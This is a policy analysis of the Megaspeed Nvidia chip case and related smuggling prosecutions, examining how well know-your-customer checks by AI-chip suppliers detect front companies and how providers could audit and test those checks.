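These figures may not have been public in time. A Singapore company whose financial year ends in December normally has until the end of July to file its accounts, so the 2023 accounts could have appeared a month after the first shipments. But a supplier could have asked for them, along with loan agreements or evidence of customers' deposits. It is normal for a new cloud company with a lender to buy far more than its own cash could cover, but such a company should be able to name the lender easily.

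More than a year later, The New York Times still could not establish where the billions came from. Part of the answer emerged in November 2026. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers. BIS put Apex on the Entity List along with Megaspeed. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to protect its reputation.

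Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* says that Culper Research, an investment firm, identified a $2.9 billion expansion of Megaspeed's balance sheet in the Singapore filings. Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its interpretation needs care, but anyone can check the filings. A company's assets can't grow by $2.9 billion without matching debt, deposits or new capital, and the notes to the accounts should at least give the type of funding.

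Most of the chips reached Speedmatrix through Aivres, a California server maker that was better placed than Nvidia to see who paid. WireScreen identifies Aivres as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology group that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy from Nvidia because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. Customer checks therefore depended heavily on a reseller whose parent was barred from buying the chips.

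Accounts differ on who owns Aivres. According to Bollwerk, a listed Chinese state company owns one third of it through its parent. The difference will matter if the Affiliates Rule, which has a 50 percent threshold, returns in January 2027.

### The customers

The human resources manager said most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. Cryptopolitan reported that Bloomberg had also found by December 2025 that Megaspeed leased capacity to Alibaba.

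That information would not have justified refusing the order in 2024. Renting out computing power did not count as an export at the time, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote access rule only in November 2026, after all the reported purchases.

The customers' identities would have mattered more in combination with the funding. The headquarters test covers chips "for" a Chinese company, so the question would be whether Alibaba had funded the purchase of particular servers for its own use or was one of many tenants paying ordinary rent. A supplier that had asked for both the tenant contracts and the financing documents could have begun to distinguish these cases, though either set would have looked unremarkable on its own.

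### Purchases against means

The case was weakest on plausibility, and much of the evidence for this was in the delivery papers. Speedmatrix was a few months old when it began receiving the servers. The address on its shipping records was a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. Its office in Johor was on the upper floors of a shopping mall, where an administrator told a reporter it was "not clear" what the company did.

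BIS published its red flags for AI chips, including those about addresses, only in May 2025, after most of the shipments that The New York Times counted had arrived. But the older guidance would also have justified a phone call about a $25 million server delivery addressed to a shopfront.

That June shipment contained H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that the United States restricted in October 2023. A Malaysian buyer might have wanted them because leftover stock was cheap, or because it was buying for a customer whose engineers already used them.

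The largest discrepancy is between the number of chips that arrived and the number that visitors saw. Thairath Online reports imports of at least $4.6 billion and about 136,000 chips by November 2025, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half were Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. That is about $34,000 a chip across all the imports, close to what such servers cost per chip, so the two figures are at least consistent.

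Cryptopolitan reports that Nvidia staff who visited the data centres saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* carries Bloomberg's summary that imports exceeded what Nvidia saw by tens of thousands of chips.

The missing chips could have been in warehouses, at sites Nvidia did not visit, in transit between countries or with another lawful buyer. Some may also have been delivered after the visits. But it is difficult to run this many chips unnoticed. At the earlier estimate of 2 megawatts for 1,024 H200s, 136,000 chips would need about 270 megawatts, and electricity contracts that large leave records. In October 2025 Nvidia described what it had seen as "a small commercial cloud". That may have been accurate for the sites it visited, but the location of the remaining hardware would still need to be explained.

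Trade records are too imprecise to settle the matter. The New York Times counted nearly $2 billion of shipments to Speedmatrix by June 2025 and found that deliveries of advanced chips had stopped by late July. For 2024 to 2026, Culper attributes the whole $4.6 billion to Speedmatrix and says about $4 billion of it came from Aivres. Bloomberg's count includes Indonesia. A supplier would have needed Aivres's invoices and the serial numbers to get a reliable figure.

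The boxed products that BIS saw in September 2024 are similarly ambiguous. They worried officials because some companies show inspectors their chips and then ship them elsewhere, but a data centre under construction also has products in boxes. A second visit a month later, with a list of serial numbers, would have distinguished between these explanations far better than the first visit could.

### What a supplier could have decided

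In November 2023, a careful supplier would probably have found no legal reason to refuse Megaspeed. It had a Singaporean owner, no match on any list and a plausible plan in a market where new cloud companies were appearing every month. Nvidia officials said it raised no red flags and that they saw it as a newcomer that would compete with American cloud firms. In October 2025, Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that he saw "many red flags" in its ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned entities. By then, the Chinese former parent and the two quick sales had already been on record for almost two years.

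By June 2024 there was enough to hold the order. The supplier could have asked for:

- the bank or investor providing the money;
- proof of what Swiftdata paid for Megaspeed, and any agreement to sell it back;
- the place where Alice Huang and the other managers worked;
- the tenants' names and contracts;
- the site's electricity contract and installation dates.

Megaspeed might have had good answers to all of these questions. If it had produced a financing agreement with an Alibaba subsidiary, the supplier would have faced a legal question about whether the chips were "for" a Chinese company, and could have asked BIS for an opinion. Under the law as it stood in 2024, the answer might have been favourable. The checks would then have led to a documented sale with conditions, including a right to count the chips, rather than a refusal.

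US officials told Nvidia of their concerns after the September 2024 inspection. The New York Times doesn't date that warning, but its figures suggest that about half of the $2 billion arrived after the inspection. Continuing to supply Megaspeed without a full inventory from that point is much harder to defend than the original approval. Nvidia can reply that its own visits found no diversion, and that BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List at any time but didn't do so until November 2026.

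Bain Capital's data-centre business removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Eviction limits the landlord's legal risk, but a tenant that owns its servers takes them with it, and anyone monitoring them has to find them again.

### The investigations and the denials

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. After the June 2025 inspection, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. In their joint statement, the departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", wording that leaves open whether there was any.

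There are two accounts of why Commerce stopped its part of the Megaspeed investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report on the lawyer's intervention. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to that request, which fits the joint statement better. Both accounts could be true, since the lawyer may have complained before the Justice Department made its request.

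BIS listed Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three related companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Other Megaspeed affiliates are not named on the list, and ownership alone won't subject them to its restrictions unless the Affiliates Rule takes effect again.

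Singapore's investigation is different, and perhaps narrower. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) describes it as an investigation of potential export-control violations, while China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) cites a report that it concerns corporate fraud and misleading suppliers. A fraud investigation would fit Singapore's position that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, and on 23 November it advised data centres to cut links with firms on the US blacklist.

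Since December 2025, Megaspeed has relied on a statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it repeatedly over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Neither statement can reflect the US government's view, because the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to inventory its chips and review its compliance. If Megaspeed publishes a complete inventory or gives it to the authorities, checking the serial numbers against Aivres's invoices could resolve the main question about the hardware.

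Until then, it remains unproven that any chip Megaspeed bought went to China. The New York Times reported in 2025 that US officials suspected this but had no conclusive evidence, and the 2026 announcements didn't add any. It is also unproven that Tan holds the company for someone else or that a Chinese company controls it. The suspicion that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence is based on unpublished material, and the Chinese government denies it.

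### Conflicts of interest at a supplier

Every supplier that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest, because it earns money only if it approves them. Megaspeed bought $2 billion of Nvidia technology in a year. That was less than 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales of about $115 billion, so Nvidia could easily have done without it, but an order that size could decide a regional sales team's bonuses for the year.

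Megaspeed had a more personal conflict too. In November 2026 Nvidia opened an inquiry into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had acknowledged an intimate relationship with Alice Huang. The two are not related. He resigned, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS listed Megaspeed. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that national security or its own secrets were compromised.

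It isn't clear when the relationship began, and no public evidence shows that it affected a sale. There is some evidence that it didn't, since Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, while Alice Huang was still there. Morgan Stanley had projected that Megaspeed would buy up to $3.2 billion of Nvidia's top computers over the following year. But Nvidia stopped only after Commerce had asked for its sales records, and outsiders can't tell whether its compliance staff would have acted without that request.

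A social relationship between the seller's chief executive and the customer's can weaken a check even if nobody gives an improper order. An analyst who knows about it may ask fewer questions or accept an inadequate answer. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the person with the connection declares it and stays out of the decision. Recusal doesn't work for a chief executive if everyone who takes over the decision still reports to them. The file should then go to independent directors, with an outside lawyer who reports to them and not to management.

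A supplier can also reduce the ordinary commercial conflict of interest by keeping compliance staff's pay separate from sales, letting them hold an order without a sales manager's consent, and recording every attempt by an executive to get a held order released. For the largest customers, somebody other than the seller should count the chips. Even if Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed were thorough, an independent auditor's finding would have been more useful to BIS, and to Nvidia when it had to defend its decision.

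Public statements need the same separation. In October 2025, four months after putting Megaspeed on the "no sell" list, Nvidia told The New York Times that it had found no evidence of diversion. It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. Nvidia may have had good reasons to keep quiet during a criminal investigation, but other suppliers and landlords could have read its statement as clearance for a customer that Nvidia itself had stopped serving.

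## How well such checks have worked

Nobody knows what share of front companies these checks catch, because a front that succeeds looks like an ordinary customer in the seller's files, and one that gives up at the questionnaire usually leaves no trace. The evidence comes from prosecutions, researchers who posed as customers, and half a century of similar checks in banking. It suggests that persistent questioning can stop a careless buyer but achieves much less when someone on the selling side wants the order to go through.

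### Five prosecutions

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty, and so has Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case. The other entries in the table are based only on charges.

| Case | Status | Check that could have caught it | Check that would probably have missed it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Charges, November 2025 | Comparing the order with the buyer's business | List screening | Not given in the announcement; agents stopped two of four shipments |
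| Hao Global, Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | Asking for accounts and the source of the money | Tracing the ultimate parent | Not given in the announcement |
| Orders for two Thai companies | Charges, March 2026 | Verifying the end user, which worked | A signed certification | The seller's questions, and an anonymous tip to BIS |
| Super Micro servers | One guilty plea, October 2026; charges against three others | Switching on the servers during an inspection | Counting labelled boxes | Not given in the announcement |
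| Servers sent through Singapore | Charges, February 2025 | Confirming the end user with the data centre | A statement from the buyer | An anonymous tip |

The crudest front was a Florida company called Janford Realtor. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used the company, which never took part in a property deal, to send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips. In FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the US attorney asked why "a realty company from Tampa" was sending such chips to Malaysia and Thailand.

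Any seller could have asked that question. But prosecutors allege that the owner of the Alabama electronics company that supplied the chips was part of the conspiracy, so a company further up the supply chain would have had to ask it. That company may never have heard of Janford. Fortune (2025) reported that the group also ordered through a second, unnamed American company.

Hao Global's finances were the weak point in the Texas case. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export over about eight months at $160 million or more. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire from China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the US attorney describing Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources".

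Ownership tracing would have found an American company with an owner in Texas. Asking for the company's financial statements would have been much more useful, since a company without assets needs somebody else's money to buy $160 million of chips. The wire transfers from China may have been harder for a chip seller to notice, because if Hsu paid from an American account, only his bank could see where the money had come from.

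### The orders that sellers stopped

The clearest success involved two orders that never shipped. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that Tommy Shad English, a Georgia businessman, ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million towards them in January 2024.

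English then asked the server maker to add two associates to an email thread about the compliance review. The server maker replied that one associate's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. The chip maker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but couldn't. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the server maker put the order on hold and returned the payment. In April, English tried again with a different Thai company, and that order failed too.

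An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the complaint shows "our due diligence process works well". It did in this case, but the server maker had accepted $20 million before anyone raised the problem, and a careless email prompted its questions. A better-prepared buyer would have included a Thai employee in the thread. The chip maker's attempt to contact the end user is stronger evidence that the process works, because it did not depend on the buyer making a mistake.

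An informant had also sent BIS screenshots of English's emails in early 2024, so agents might have stopped the shipment even if the seller had approved the order.

### The order that allegedly got through

Super Micro, the California server maker, had a compliance team, end-user records and an audit programme, but prosecutors say people inside and outside the company defeated all three. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of its servers in 2024 and 2025, using false records that named itself as the end user. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

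The accused include Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the manufacturer and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

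When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. An inspector comparing the stickers with a shipping list could have found every number in place, but switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas in minutes.

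A seller could also have asked for the buyer's electricity contract. At the $320,000 a server assumed for Heron Ltd, $2.5 billion buys about 7,800 servers, which would need roughly 120 megawatts. The buyer's reputation may have made such large orders look natural. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites anonymous sources who identify the buyer as a key company in Thailand's national AI effort.

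On 8 December 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that connects the scheme to Megaspeed. The indictment adds a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. Shao is also a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. In The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025.

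If Super Micro's account is right, its compliance team identified Megaspeed as a doubtful buyer four months before Nvidia stopped selling to it. But the refusal may only have changed the name on the order. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

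Questionnaires do little when a senior executive at the seller knows who the true customer is and helps to hide it. In both the Florida and Super Micro cases, prosecutors accuse someone on the selling side. This risk is the best argument for having outsiders count the chips.

### False statements as evidence

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Prosecutors valued the case at about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, then the minister for law and home affairs, said the servers came from Dell and Super Micro, may have contained Nvidia chips, and had gone on to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The police began investigating after an anonymous tip, and the court adjourned the case several times in 2025 while they gathered evidence abroad.

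Singapore doesn't consider itself obliged to enforce American export controls, so its case rests instead on the buyers' alleged false statements to the suppliers. The certificates English signed serve a similar purpose in the American case. A written declaration rarely stops a buyer who is determined to lie, but it can make that buyer easier to prosecute, even in a country with no equivalent of the headquarters test.

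### Restricted chips found in Chinese records

In September 2026, C4ADS looked for chips that had already arrived in China. Its analysts read Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and counted only chips that the records named. They found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of contracts worth millions of dollars. The suppliers were companies without credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

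C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips in Southeast Asian trade data. The shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

These figures are small. The university purchases total seven eight-chip servers, and the average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the assumed price of one H200 server. C4ADS thinks its count almost certainly understates the true volume. The Super Micro charges support this, since the $510 million that allegedly reached China in three weeks is 38 times the value of all 50 shipments.

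The small purchases still show what checks on large buyers would miss. A university that buys four chips from a local supplier never fills in an American seller's questionnaire. Even if the university is on the Entity List, the seller's screening can't catch it because nobody has given the seller its name. The only useful check is on the company that first sold the chips abroad, perhaps three or four sales earlier. The procurement records also can't show when the chips left the United States or which seller failed to question its buyer.

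Estimates of total smuggling are much larger and very uncertain. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion.

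Dennis puts the total for four federal cases brought since November 2025 at $974 million. That includes the October 2026 arrest described in Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, and it mixes chip values with payment values. The total would be less than a quarter of one year's smuggling on the median estimate, even though the cases cover more than two years of conduct.

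Neither comparison gives a failure rate for KYC. That would require knowing how many of the smuggled chips came from sellers that did proper checks, and how many front companies gave up or never tried because of the checks. Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample, probably with too many estate agencies and too few well-funded data centres.

### Researchers who posed as customers

An experiment can avoid the problem of unknown cases, because the researchers know which customers are suspicious. The best-known experiment concerns firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify each company's real owner.

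For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman invented 21 consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Most firms got two emails, months apart and from different consultants. The researchers randomly varied who the customer was and what the email offered, then sorted the replies by whether the firm asked for certified proof of identity, a weaker document or nothing.

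Of the firms that replied, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity document at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

The variations are more relevant to chip sellers:

- **Apparent terrorist financing.** Some customers came from countries associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. They got fewer replies, but the firms that did answer were no stricter about documents.
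- **Apparent corruption.** Customers who worked in government procurement in countries known for corruption got much the same treatment as a Norwegian or a New Zealander.
- **A reminder of the rules.** Mentioning the international standard, or even the penalties for breaking it, did not make firms more likely to comply.
- **An offer to pay extra.** Requests for certified documents fell sharply.

The first two results count against any system that relies on sellers to check riskier customers more closely. Some firms avoided obviously suspicious customers by not answering them, which protects the firm but sends the customer to a less careful seller.

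These were first replies to an email, and nobody completed a purchase, so some of the firms might have asked for documents later. A company registration costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, which pays for very little checking. A seller negotiating a $41 million order has weeks to ask questions, but it also has much more to gain from ignoring the answers, and the offer to pay extra weakened compliance most.

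Related tests have had broadly similar results. In a smaller study published in 2010, Sharman had approached 54 firms in 22 countries, and 17 of the firms offered an anonymous company. The three researchers later used their method to test banks, requesting business accounts for companies with different risk profiles. In *Banking Bad?*, they again reported that a company's apparent risk had little effect on the response.

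The test most like a chip sale took place in 2009. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a front company and used invented identities to buy from American suppliers a dozen sensitive items, including military equipment and parts with both civilian and weapons uses. Investigators then posted harmless copies of some of the items abroad without being detected. The GAO stressed that most of the sales were legal, because the suppliers had no duty to check a domestic buyer. Much the same gap exists when a California firm with Chinese owners takes delivery in California.

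### What bank checks cost and catch

Banks have done these checks for longer and at a much larger scale, so their costs are a useful warning. LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated from a survey that financial-crime compliance cost institutions $206 billion worldwide in 2023, but it sells compliance software and so has a reason to publish large numbers. In a more careful study of 11 American banks, the GAO found in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules cost the smallest banks about 2 percent of their operating expenses and the largest less than 1 percent.

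These checks seem to recover little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of the money laundered worldwide, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol estimated that EU countries ultimately confiscated 1.1 percent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In one year they had spent about $2.4 billion, reviewed 16 million alerts and sent the government 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. That is one report for every 25 alerts, and about $3,750 spent per report. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4 percent of the reports.

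In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering rules intercept less than 0.1 percent of criminal money, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

That ratio is only a rough guess, because nobody knows the total amount of criminal money. It also measures only confiscation, which is one benefit of the checks among several. In a GAO survey, an estimated 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Low follow-up figures may miss some of this use, because an investigator can search the database without telling the bank. The checks presumably also deter some criminals from opening an account, because they expect questions.

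Defenders of the system can't measure that deterrence either. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that governments have not collected the data needed to show whether the rules reduce crime. After five decades, neither side can show what the rules achieve. Regulators of computing power could avoid this problem by collecting data from the start.

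### Which lessons apply to chips

The cost problem that banks face with these checks mostly does not apply to sellers of AI computing power. Banks check hundreds of millions of customers, many of whom bring in a few dollars a year. A $2,000 check would add only 0.6 percent to the price of a single H200 server, though cost remains a problem for small cloud rentals.

A chip seller that refuses an order prevents the export itself, at least until the buyer finds another source, whereas a bank that spots dirty money has usually found a crime already committed. A money launderer can also turn to cash, property or another bank. Few companies design and build advanced AI servers, so a refused buyer has fewer alternatives, provided those companies don't sell to buyers that the others have turned down.

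A small market makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A large bank confirms thousands of frauds a year and can adjust its software to match them, while a chip seller might confirm two. Two cases are too few to tell whether the seller's checks catch nine in ten front companies or one in two, and a software vendor that promises a specific detection rate for chip buyers probably has no data to support it.

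Banks' experience with incentives applies fully to compute providers. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 to conspiring to commit money laundering. It had kept its spending on controls flat while it grew. Although the bank had policies, staff and software, prosecutors found that its automated system had left 92 percent of its transactions by volume unmonitored over six years. A compute provider could also leave most of its business unchecked by exempting resellers, repeat customers or orders that a senior executive brings in.

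### Testing a provider's own checks

A provider should first calculate what share of the chips it shipped or rented out last year, measured in total processing performance (TPP), went to customers with a complete file. If the share is 60 percent, completing the remaining files is a higher priority than improving the name-matching software.

A provider can then test its checks with mystery buyers. An outside firm forms a few real companies, gives them owners and a cover story, and has them place orders that the provider should reject under its own rules. One company might refuse to identify its parent, and another might have a site with only a third of the power it needs. The testers need legal advice and the board's written permission. They mustn't forge official documents or impersonate a listed party, and they cancel the orders before anything ships. Sales and compliance staff should not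 know that a test is under way.

Randomly varying one detail of the test orders can help show whether it affects staff decisions. Suppose 40 test orders are identical, except that half offer 10 percent above the list price. If staff hold 18 of the 20 orders at list price but only 12 of the 20 at the higher price, the extra money probably influenced them, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. The provider can test for discrimination in the same way by varying only the directors' names.

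Small tests give imprecise results. If a provider catches 18 of 20 mystery buyers, its measured rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Many providers receive too few large orders to hide 20 false ones among them, and staff who expect tests may treat every new customer differently for a while. A regulator could run the same test across dozens of resellers, much as the GAO did.

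The Super Micro allegations suggest a test that most programmes would leave out. In this test, a senior executive who knows about the exercise asks the compliance team to release an order on hold because the customer is important. The team passes if it refuses and records the request.

Audits of closed files can find errors that a staged order can't. The auditor picks past approvals at random, removes the decision, and gives the evidence to an analyst who has not seen the case. If the second analyst finds a missed Chinese parent in 3 of 100 files, the best estimate is 60 such misses among 2,000 approvals, with a plausible range of about 12 to 170. The sample should also include refusals, because an audit of approvals alone can only make the provider stricter. It should include customers just below each threshold as well. In the illustrative system described earlier, a cluster of tenants at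 2.9 million TPP would suggest that buyers have learned where the full questionnaire begins.

The provider also needs a record of the cases it missed. Fronts come to light through indictments, new Entity List entries, tips, journalists' work and repair requests from countries where the hardware should not be. Each time, the provider searches its past customers and notes which check failed and whether the evidence existed at the time. If outside sources expose ten of its customers as fronts and its own checks had already flagged six, its catch rate for those ten is 60 percent. Its catch rate across all fronts is probably lower, because fronts that are hard for a seller to detect are often hard for police and reporters to detect too.

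One provider may take years to collect ten such cases. BIS could ask every large seller for the same few figures each year, such as coverage, orders held, orders refused and buyers later found to be fronts, and publish the totals. It would then have enough cases to compare one check with another.
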